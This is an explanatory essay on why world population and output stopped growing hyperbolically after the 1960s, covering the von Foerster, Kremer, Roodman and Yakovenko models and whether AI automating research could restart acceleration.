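# Why World Economic Growth Stopped Accelerating After the 1960s, and Whether AI Could Restart It

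## What hyperbolic growth is and why its end raises a question about AI

Growth is hyperbolic when its percentage rate rises as the thing growing gets larger. Money in a savings account with a fixed interest rate, by contrast, grows at the same percentage rate whatever the balance. The human population and the world economy apparently grew hyperbolically over most of recorded history. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) relies on rough estimates that, ten thousand years ago, the world economy took about 3,000 years to double, and that by 1900 it took only 20 to 30 years.

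Then the acceleration ended. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, and growth in world output slowed soon after. Income per person in the richest countries had already been growing at a steady rate for decades. Economists disagree about why the acceleration ended. Some of their explanations imply that growth could speed up again if artificial intelligence lets machines do the work of people, while others give much less reason to expect it.

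### Output, the frontier and productivity

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. It also equals population times average income, because whatever buyers spend becomes somebody's income. GWP can therefore double because there are twice as many people, or because the same people earn twice as much. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output grew mostly through population growth. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts GWP at $74 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in what money buys in each country.

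Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that others have already worked out. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it tends to fade as a country gets rich, as it did in Japan. The frontier is the group of richest and most productive economies, which have nobody left to copy. The United States usually represents it. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that frontier income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, a pace that doubles it every 35 years. GWP growth kept rising between 1900 and 1960, even though frontier income was already growing steadily, because more countries were catching up.

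Total factor productivity (TFP) is the usual measure of technology, which here means know-how and not the gadgets that embody it. Nobody can count know-how directly, so economists infer it. They start from an equation such as

Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

in which Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour and A is TFP. The two exponents add up to 1, so twice the workers with twice the factories produce twice the output, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy next to the first. Suppose that in some year capital grows by 3%, labour by 1% and output by 3%. Capital accounts for 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The remaining 1.4 points are growth in TFP. This remainder takes in better ideas, along with anything else that the figures for capital and labour miss.

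### Two growth equations

A quantity y that grows exponentially obeys

dy/dt = s·y

where dy/dt is the amount that y gains per year and s is a constant. Dividing by y gives the percentage growth rate, which is s at every size. The doubling time is constant too: about 23 years at 3% a year, and between two and three years at 30%.

Hyperbolic growth takes one change:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate is now s·y^B, where the scale exponent B sets how strongly growth responds to size. If B = 0, the equation reduces to the exponential one, but if B is above 0, the growth rate rises with y and growth is hyperbolic.

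The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population in 1960 and, half in jest, predicted that population would become infinite in November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, recounts their observation that hyperbolic growth requires contact between the members of a population, while exponential growth does not. If two towns each grow at 2% a year, their combined population also grows at 2%, whether or not they interact. But if two isolated economies of equal size merged and B was 1, the growth rate of both would double. The natural explanation is that each could now copy the other's inventions.

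A substitution shows where the equation leads. Take u = y^(−B), a number that shrinks as y gets larger. Under the hyperbolic equation u falls by the same amount, sB, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line hits zero on a definite date, and when u is zero, y is infinite. Written out, with y₀ for the starting size,

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

and the infinity comes at

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

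The starting growth rate is s·y₀^B, so this date comes 1/(B × that rate) years after the start. An economy growing at 1% a year would reach infinity in 100 years if B is 1, and in about 182 years if B is 0.55. When B = 1, the solution is a constant divided by the time remaining. The graph of such a function is a hyperbola, which is why this growth is called hyperbolic.

Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) gives a simple example. A population of 100 million in the year 1 takes 1,000 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. The doubling times never add up to more than 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before about the year 2000. In this example, B = 1. With B = 0.55, each doubling multiplies the growth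 rate by 2^0.55, an increase of about 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long.

| Years taken by | B = 0 (exponential) | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2nd doubling | 1,000 | 683 | 500 |
| 3rd doubling | 1,000 | 467 | 250 |
| 4th doubling | 1,000 | 319 | 125 |
| 5th doubling | 1,000 | 218 | 63 |
| All doublings together | no limit | about 3,150 | 2,000 |

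Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Estimates for population are higher. The economist Michael Kremer estimated 1.22 in 1993, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reproduces constants fitted by von Foerster's group that correspond to a B of about 1. The same paper finds that world output between 1 and 1973 CE rose in inverse proportion to the square of the time remaining, which implies a B of 0.5, close to Roodman's figure. The population and output estimates need not conflict. If output grows as the square of population, because income per person rises with population, then a B of 1 for population implies a B of 0.5 for output.

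### Why nobody takes the infinity literally

The equation reaches infinity partly because it treats growth as continuous, with each gain contributing to further growth the moment it arrives. With B = 1, s = 1 and a starting size of 1, it reaches infinity after exactly one unit of time. If the same rule runs in whole steps instead, so that each period adds the square of the current size, the sequence goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and stays finite at every step. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) makes the same point about its own model, which reproduces the hyperbolic history of population but diverges only in its continuous approximation. Roodman counts the time that real inventions take to spread among the reasons no economy could follow the formula to infinity.

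Biology and physics also limit growth. Women can bear only so many children, however much food there is, so a population cannot keep doubling in less and less time. Infinite output would need infinite energy and materials.

The formula must therefore fail at some point before t_c. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpreted the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. They put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years, but concluded that the change had probably already begun because population growth had peaked around 1970. Roodman similarly interprets an infinity as a sign that some factor left out of the model has started to matter, much as classical mechanics becomes inaccurate near the speed of light.

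None of this rules out a great deal of acceleration first. Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth of 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55, growth rises from 3% to 30% over six doublings of output and gets there about six years before the infinity. The curve could therefore be wrong about its last few years and still be right about growth reaching 30%. As one comparison for scale, Davidson uses mobile phones. The first commercial model went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and allowed half an hour of talk; by 2021 around 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken four years.

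### From the broken curve to AI

Alexander labelled his April 2019 essay, subtitled "The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. On his account, for most of history any gain in wealth meant more food, which supported more people, some of whom had ideas that raised wealth again. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at each date. Until about 1960, the doubling times fell along a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, but then they stopped falling. He attributes this to couples beginning to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Machines made up for some of the missing workers, since a tractor does the work of many farmhands, but they did not invent anything, so the number of inventors no longer grew in proportion to wealth.

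Alexander's graph is weaker evidence than it looks because its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. This spreads out the latest points and makes the break look sharper than it would with a later reference year. Alexander called the choice of 2020 arbitrary, though he reported a similar pattern with the size of the economy on that axis.

Alexander's essay goes on to argue that if money can buy more AI systems and those systems can do research, then wealth can again produce more researchers and "hyperbolic growth is back on", at least until some other bottleneck appears. The systems need not be much cleverer than people, as long as more spending produces more of them. When a reader of Slate Star Codex objected that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it replaced them, Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough to restart hyperbolic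 growth. One AI assistant might double a scientist's progress without a second assistant tripling it. In that case, the gain would happen once and the growth rate would not keep rising.

*Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a compatible judgement. It says that growth fell well behind its historical trend during the 20th century, and that the economy could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. Machine intelligence that can substitute for human labour might lift that limit.

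Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had a practical interest in this question. It funded work on the risks of advanced AI and had to decide how much to give that work compared with causes such as pandemic preparedness or farm animal welfare. Roodman, who worked there, wanted to know whether the mathematical pattern of past growth could help predict the future. He published his model of GWP in June 2020.

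The organisation's forecasts about AI made the question more pointed. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had used the term "transformative AI" for AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year. In a draft report, she put the chance of it at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Economics offered a possible check on these high odds. If there were strong grounds to expect growth of around 3% a year for the rest of the century, Cotra's estimates would have to be too high. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, prompted Davidson to investigate whether such grounds existed.

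Davidson argued in 2021 that economics provides no such grounds. He estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century, and at least a 25% chance that growth will slow so much that by 2100 the world economy doubles only about every 50 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review that builds on his work, likewise starts from the idea that AI could bring back increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input that can be increased by investing output would more than double output.

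How strongly past acceleration supports such a forecast depends on why the acceleration stopped. There are four main explanations. Alexander and Davidson both attribute it to falling birth rates, which meant that more output no longer led to more people to find ideas. A second explanation is that ideas may have become so much harder to find that growth would have levelled off even with high birth rates. A third is the sharp productivity slowdown in rich countries after 1973, which may have had little to do with either birth rates or the difficulty of research. The most radical is that growth never followed a hyperbolic trend. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines this possibility by testing the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the Neolithic Revolution, when farming began, until the 20th century.

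## How far population and output have fallen below the curve

World population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, world output growth after 1973, and growth in frontier income per person around 1900, so an explanation that fits one of these dates may not fit the others.

### The doomsday formula

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reversed this assumption for human beings. People can communicate, so a larger population may cooperate better against the hazards of nature and grow faster as a result. To test the idea, the three authors searched the literature for estimates of world population and found 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out any that seemed to be copies of one another and fitted a curve to the rest:

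N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is close to 1, N is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. The critical date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also worked out how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

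The的 year came from the statistics, but the margin of 5.5 years was too wide to justify naming a day. The day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026), and in 2026 it fell on a Friday. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted to show that growth could not continue as it had, and they called for some way of holding the average family to just over two children.

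The day has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The formula gives about 480 billion for the middle of 2026. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, which the campaign group Population Matters lists by year in *World population*.

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
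| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.70 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

### Why the total stayed above the curve until the 1990s

World population growth peaked at 2.12% in 1963, stayed above 2% until 1971 and then fell, with a few pauses, to 0.96% in 2024, according to World Bank figures in FRED's *Population Growth for World*. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, which uses UN data, puts the peak at 2.3% in the same year. The actual population did not drop below the formula's until about 1994, some thirty years after growth peaked.

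The delay arose because population had first risen above the formula's figure. Death rates had fallen quickly in much of the world while birth rates were still high. In 1960 there were already 8% more people than the formula gives, and population grew faster than the formula's for the next fifteen years, so that by 1975 the gap was about 13%. After that, the formula's growth rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, but it took almost two more decades for the gap to close.

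Alan MacEachern, a historian whom Gibbs interviewed, called the formula's projections relatively accurate until about 1993. The formula looked accurate for longer than it was because its growth rate was too low in the 1960s and too high in the 1980s, and the two errors partly cancelled out in the total.

The break is clearer in the number of people added each year. If B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to population, so a population twice as large should add four times as many people a year. World population nearly doubled between 1973 and 2019, from 3.92 to 7.81 billion, so the annual gain should have risen from 76 million to about 300 million, but in 2019 it was 81 million.

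### A population peak in 2030 or in the 2080s

The physicist Victor Yakovenko dates the departure much later, to the years after 2000. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted 1 divided by population against time, which turns a hyperbola with B = 1 into a straight line. He found a nearly straight line from the early industrial era to 2000, heading for zero (an infinite population) in 2030, only four years later than the date in the 1960 paper. After 2000 the points bend away above the line. (He fits a different, slower curve to the centuries before 1700. Whether the older estimates follow a hyperbola at all is a separate dispute.)

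The choice of graph explains much of why the date is so late. The hyperbola that Yakovenko fitted gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when the real number was 6.2 billion. His graph plots 1 divided by the population in billions, so these figures become 0.12 and 0.16, and the difference is barely visible on an axis where the value for 1700 is about 1.7. This kind of graph squeezes together the recent points, where population departs from the curve.

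To describe what happens near the critical date, Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with a curve that cannot reach infinity:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

C is about 263 billion. Long before 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve nearly matches the hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 dominates and the population peaks at 263 billion / 32, or about 8.2 billion. The curve is symmetric around 2030, so the population falls back to 5.8 billion by 2062.

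Yakovenko chose an equation whose curve always has a peak in the middle, so the data helped to set the date and height of the peak but not whether there would be one. He chose the equation by analogy with quantum physics, where two curves that seem about to cross can bend away from each other instead.

He also offers a reason why growth had to slow down. Dividing the population by the number of people it gains in a year gives a rough measure of how long growth takes. On a hyperbola with B = 1, that time is the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity. Yakovenko argues that it cannot shrink much below a human lifespan, and on his curve it never falls below 64 years. But in the 1960s, when population growth peaked at 2.1% a year, the actual figure was about 47 years. On his curve, growth peaks at about 1.6% a year in 1998, a generation after real growth had begun to decline.

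Recent figures do not support a peak in 2030 either. The curve implies that population grew by about 0.6% in 2024, but the World Bank measured 0.96%. The UN projects a population of 8.30 billion for July 2026, which is more than Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion. He used World Bank totals, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but those too would have passed 8.23 billion before the end of 2025 if growth had continued at its 2024 rate. The world is still adding about 70 million people a year, and that growth would have to stop within four years for his forecast to be right.

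Population growth does not normally stop soon after birth rates fall. Where birth rates were high until recently, there are many young adults, so births can exceed deaths for decades even if each couple has only two children. The central projection in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) therefore puts the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. The report gives an 80% chance that the peak will come before 2100, up from about 30% in the UN's estimate ten years earlier.

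The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect a peak between these dates, in 2056, at 9.0 billion people. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes their August 2026 paper. They also estimate that women worldwide now have about 2.2 children each or fewer, roughly the number needed to replace their generation.

Whether population peaks in 2056 or the 2080s affects how many people will be available to do research later this century. It makes little difference to the comparison with the 1960 hyperbola, because both forecasts have growth falling toward zero, while the hyperbola has it rising toward infinity in 2026.

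### World output

Output slowed later than population, and by less. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates underlie most long-run series, estimated that world output grew about 2% a year between 1870 and 1950. Growth rose to 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, then fell to 3% over the next quarter-century. In Roodman's series, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year.

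Output growth is roughly population growth plus growth in income per person, so these figures can be split into those two parts using the UN's population totals.

| Growth per year | GWP | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 1973–1998 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Growth in GWP fell by almost two percentage points after 1973, but slower population growth directly accounts for only about 0.3 of a point. The rest came from income per person, which grew less than half as fast as before. Income per person grew faster again after 2000, helped by rapid catch-up growth in China and other poorer countries, even though population growth kept falling. Falling birth rates may still have slowed growth in the longer run by limiting the number of people who could have new ideas.

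The 3.7% figure depends partly on how output is measured. Adjusting for what money buys in each country gives more weight to poorer countries than market exchange rates do. Those countries have recently grown faster than rich ones, so the adjustment raises measured world growth.

Output grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, fast enough to double, but it did not follow a hyperbola. With B = 0.55, the doubling should have made growth about 46% faster, yet the economy was growing no faster at the end of the period than at the beginning.

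### Roodman's test of the departure

A single smooth curve leaves no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions, so it cannot show whether a shortfall is larger than chance would produce. Roodman built a model that includes chance. At each moment the growth rate is the sum of three parts:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + a random shock

The first part is the hyperbolic rule, in which y is GWP. The second, δ, is a constant that allows for decay or for growth that doesn't depend on the size of the economy. The third represents random historical shocks. An early run of bad shocks can delay growth by centuries, because a smaller economy grows more slowly.

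Roodman used GWP since 10,000 BCE, with one observation per decade after 1950, to estimate s, B, δ and the typical size of the shocks. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. The 0.55 estimate for B comes from his preferred version. In that version, half of the simulated futures that start from actual output in 2019 reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69.

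That last number follows from the form of the equation, which doesn't include limits on energy or materials. The estimate of 2047 is also less certain than its 16-year range suggests, because the range assumes the equation is right. The date also depends on the choice of data. When Roodman included estimates going back a million years and annual figures since 1950, the median became 2060. The same long series with one observation per decade gave 2041. Errors in the ancient figures matter less. Raising or lowering those figures as far as their uncertainty allows shifts the date only to 2043 or 2050.

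To find out when history departed from the model, Roodman tested the model one date at a time. For 1820, he fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, ranked at the 95th percentile of the results, meaning that about 95% of the simulated economies were smaller. He did the same for 13 other dates between 1600 and 2019.

If the model were right, the 14 ranks would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one to the next. Instead, the ranks for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above 90. The model underestimated growth in 1870 and 1913 even though its data by then included the earlier jumps in growth. From 1960 the ranks fall steadily, and Roodman counts four low ones in a row since 1990.

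The decline begins in 1960, even though world output was then growing at close to its fastest rate ever. The ranks compare growth with what the model predicts for an economy of that size, and the economy was getting much larger. Growth had to keep rising just to hold the same rank, so its rank began to fall before growth itself slowed.

Some of the later shortfall may come from the industrial revolution, because the model predicts more growth in the 20th century once its data include the growth of the 19th. But Roodman also ran a version that took every rank from a single fit to the whole series, and the ranks still fell from 1960.

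The critical date, when the curve reaches infinity, has also moved later. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2031 using data only up to 2000, and 2047 when the observations for 2010 and 2019 are added. The projected wait therefore fell only from 31 years in 2000 to 28 years in 2019. If growth had followed a true hyperbola, the date would have stayed the same and the wait would have shrunk by 19 years.

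The gap has continued to widen. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Population has fallen further behind than output. When Roodman applied the same model to population, the median date for infinity was 2175, which he attributes to the worldwide fall in birth rates.

### Income at the frontier

Income per person in the richest countries has never followed a hyperbola closely. Roodman applied his model to France because its records go back a long way and it has usually been among the richest countries. In his simulations, the French economy typically reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. Actual French incomes barely changed for thousands of years and then rose within a few centuries, and a model that can produce so sudden a rise would usually produce it much earlier.

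In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. World output in 2019 was about 99 times its level in 1820. If American income growth had responded to the size of the world economy with B = 0.55, it would have become about 12 times faster over that period. The growth rate actually rose a little during the 19th century and has stayed near 2% since about 1900.

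The slowdown after 1973 is small by comparison. In Maddison's figures, American income per person grew about 2.5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and about 2% a year over the following quarter of a century. After 50 years, that difference would leave incomes about a fifth lower than they would have been. But both rates are within the range of the previous hundred years, while a hyperbola would have required growth to rise well above that range.

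Explanations that begin with the birth rates of the 1960s fit poorly with the order of events. At the frontier, growth in income per person stopped accelerating about 60 years before world population growth peaked. American population growth slowed from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Yet American income per person grew at much the same pace throughout the 20th century, even as the world economy expanded and the country's population growth slowed.

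## How more people, more ideas and more output sped each other up

Falling birth rates can only explain why growth stopped accelerating if a growing population had been driving the acceleration. In the usual account, called the ideas loop, ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people find more ideas. Kremer turned this loop into a short mathematical model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and tested it on a million years of world population estimates and on five regions that lost contact with one another after the last ice age.

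### Malthus, Kuznets, Boserup and Lee

The idea that more output leads to more people goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that people multiply until food runs short, so better farming makes them better off only for a while. As Ashraf and Galor (2011) describe the hypothesis in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, better technology before industrialisation eventually led to a larger population, but not a significantly richer one.

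Economists have explained in two ways why more people lead to more ideas. In 1960 Simon Kuznets pointed out that a larger population contains more potential inventors, whose discoveries everyone can use. He also expected each inventor to achieve more in a large population, because people in cities can specialise and learn from one another. Ester Boserup, writing about agriculture in 1965, argued that the main cause is necessity, because people adopt more productive methods when their numbers grow too large for the old ones.

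Kremer preferred Kuznets's explanation. Incomes and the pace of invention rose together, but if hardship drove invention, people should have invented less as they became richer. This objection is strongest for recent centuries. Incomes barely changed for thousands of years before that, so necessity may still have driven invention among early farmers.

Ronald Lee combined the two links in a single model in 1988. In his model, technology grows in proportion to the logarithm of population, which rises much more slowly than population. Growth can keep speeding up, but as Roodman notes, it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer instead assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

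### Why ideas give increasing returns

Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everybody else, whereas a loaf of bread can be eaten only once. The economist Charles Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy. Millions of children in developing countries used to die of diarrhoea, partly because their parents gave them less to drink. The treatment is a recipe for dissolving cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar in water in the right proportions. Each child needs a separate packet of salts, but any number of parents can use the same recipe.

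Discovering the recipe also cost the same whether it saved a thousand children or a million. A larger population therefore benefits more from each discovery, and it also has more people who might make one.

Non-rivalry leads to increasing returns. Adding a second copy of an economy, with its own workers, machines and land, doubles output even if the copy has no inventors, because it can use the first one's designs. If technology also doubles, both copies become twice as productive, and total output is four times the original. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, connects this insight with Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on ideas and growth.

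Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if the inputs grow when output grows. Davidson calls such inputs accumulable. Capital is accumulable because people can spend part of their output on new machines. Population was accumulable too, as long as more food meant more surviving children. Land is not accumulable, and a village that doubles its workforce on the same fields will harvest less than twice as much grain. Growth therefore accelerates only if new ideas raise output fast enough to make up for the shortage of land.

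### The condition for acceleration

A simplified economy produces output from technology, people and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · L^(1−ρ)

Y is output, A is technology and L is population, which also serves as the workforce. The amount of land is set at 1, so it does not appear in the equation. The constant ρ is the share of output due to land. If ρ is 1/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, because 2^(2/3) is about 1.59.

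Income per person is Y/L, or A·L^(−ρ), which falls as the land gets more crowded. The population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. If m is the subsistence income, the population settles at

L = (A/m)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1/3, twice the technology supports 2³, or eight, times as many people at the same income.

New ideas follow a third equation:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

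Here dA/dt is the yearly increase in technology, and δ is a constant for how productive people are at finding ideas. Research crowding, λ, is the percentage by which the flow of ideas rises when research effort rises by 1%. Twice as many people find twice as many ideas if λ is 1, but fewer than that if λ is below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The difficulty of ideas, β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β = 0, a population of constant size raises technology by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, it raises technology by the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If β is above 1, the absolute amount also shrinks each year.

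Putting the expression for L into the equation for ideas gives

dA/dt = δ · m^(−λ/ρ) · A^(1−β+λ/ρ)

Everything in front of the last A is constant, so this is the hyperbolic equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with technology as y and B equal to λ/ρ − β. **Growth accelerates only if λ/ρ is greater than β.**

When technology improves by 1%, the land can support about 1/ρ% more people, who increase the flow of ideas by λ/ρ%. The improvement also makes further growth β% harder to achieve. If λ/ρ is greater than β, the growth rate rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ/ρ is smaller, growth slows down.

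The scale exponent B for population is λ − ρβ, which is positive under the same condition. Output has the same exponent here because income per person stays at subsistence. Kremer's simplest version sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so B is 1 and the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

Suppose ρ = 1/3, λ = 1 and β = 1, and a population of 5 million is growing by 0.03% a year. When technology doubles, the population rises eightfold, to 40 million, and adds eight times as much to technology each year. Because technology is already twice as large, its growth rate is four times as high. Population always grows three times as fast as technology, because 1/ρ is 3, so its growth rate also quadruples, to 0.12% a year.

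| Technology | Population | Technology gained per year | Growth of technology | Growth of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 40 million | 0.0008 | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 320 million | 0.0064 | 0.16% | 0.48% |
| 8 | 2,560 million | 0.0512 | 0.64% | 1.92% |

The first and last rows of the table are close to real history. In Kremer's data, the world's population was 5 million in 5000 BCE and grew by about 0.03% a year over the next thousand years. It was 2.5 billion in 1950 and grew by 1.8% a year over the next decade. Between them, the table's growth rates are much too high. In 1100 there were 320 million people, but population grew by only 0.12% a year over the next century, a quarter of the rate in the table.

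Suppose instead that β is 4 and nothing else changes. Then λ/ρ, which is 3, is less than β. When technology doubles, the population still grows eightfold, but each person adds only an eighth as much as before. Technology gains the same absolute amount per year, so its growth rate halves.

The condition is easier to meet when land matters less. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share, since landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies do some work besides farming. If people can also use output to make tools, more of the inputs can be accumulated. In one of his examples, labour has a share of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1. With λ = 1, λ/ρ is then 10, well above even modern estimates that put β at about 3. With land's share at one-third, the economy would be close to the dividing line under the same estimates.

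This derivation assumes that the shares and exponents stay fixed and that research effort rises with output. In Kremer's model, research effort rises because more output supports more people, and each person's chance of having an idea stays the same. If societies stop having more children as they grow richer, the derivation no longer holds.

The simple model also lets population adjust instantly, which real populations cannot do. In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to grow, so as technology improves faster, population falls further behind what the land could support and income per person rises above subsistence. He adds that birth rates fall once people are rich enough, so the loop eventually raises incomes to the point where population growth slows.

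### A million years of population estimates

If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of how many people were alive, the population would have grown at the same percentage rate whatever its size. To test this, Kremer collected 38 estimates of world population between 1,000,000 BCE and 1990. For each of the 37 periods between them, he compared the growth rate with the population at the start.

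Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the simple model requires. Differences in population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

That 92% depends heavily on the last two centuries, when both population and its growth were far higher than before. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, because short-lived shocks average out over them, the figure fell to 62%, but the slope hardly changed, at 0.50. Leaving out everything before 200 BCE also gave a similar slope, and three other estimates of world population by historians and demographers gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

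The ancient figures are rough, but random errors in them would tend to hide the relationship Kremer found, in which larger populations grew faster. If the estimate for one date is too low, a small population appears to grow quickly by the next date, which is the opposite pattern. Errors that ran in the same direction for thousands of years would be more serious.

Roodman objects that Kremer's method adds a separate random error to each period instead of modeling how a shock, such as a plague, affects later growth. The standard error on Kremer's estimate of 1.22 for B is therefore less trustworthy than it looks.

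That estimate comes from data up to 1960. Kremer's four versions of the calculation give values of B from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weights the periods and whether he includes the years after 1960. All four are above zero, as λ/ρ > β requires. But B depends on both λ and β, and population data alone are not enough to estimate each one separately.

This leaves room for a very different explanation, in which extra people contribute nothing to research (λ = 0) but each idea makes further ideas much easier to find. With ρ = 1/3 and β = −3, B is again 1. Population would then rise with technology and appear to drive its growth without affecting it.

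Kremer rejects this version because it doesn't fit the 20th century. With β = −3, technology would grow eight times faster each time it doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration. He admits that ideas might have made further ideas easier to find until recently and then stopped doing so, but he thinks it more plausible that research needs people.

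He also used modern growth rates to estimate λ and β separately. If technology and population both grow at steady rates, extra research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With technology growing 2% a year and population 1%, β × 2% must equal λ × 1%. Combining this with B = 1 and ρ = 1/3 gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so λ/ρ is 3.6, six times β.

A λ above 1 means that researchers become more productive as their numbers grow, as Kuznets expected. Later models often assume the reverse. Charles Jones's 2001 model, as Davidson describes it, has λ between 0 and 1 because extra researchers bring diminishing returns. The estimate of 1.2 also assumes that the same exponents apply to ancient farmers and modern laboratories.

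### Five regions after the ice age

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island then had almost no contact until about 1500 CE. Comparing them is one way to test whether larger populations produce more technology when they cannot copy from each other.

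Nobody counted the people in these regions in 10,000 BCE, so Kremer used land area as a proxy for initial population. He assumed that all five regions began with the same technology and population density. His estimates for about 1500 are as follows.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
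| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but according to Jared Diamond, whose account Kremer follows, they lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

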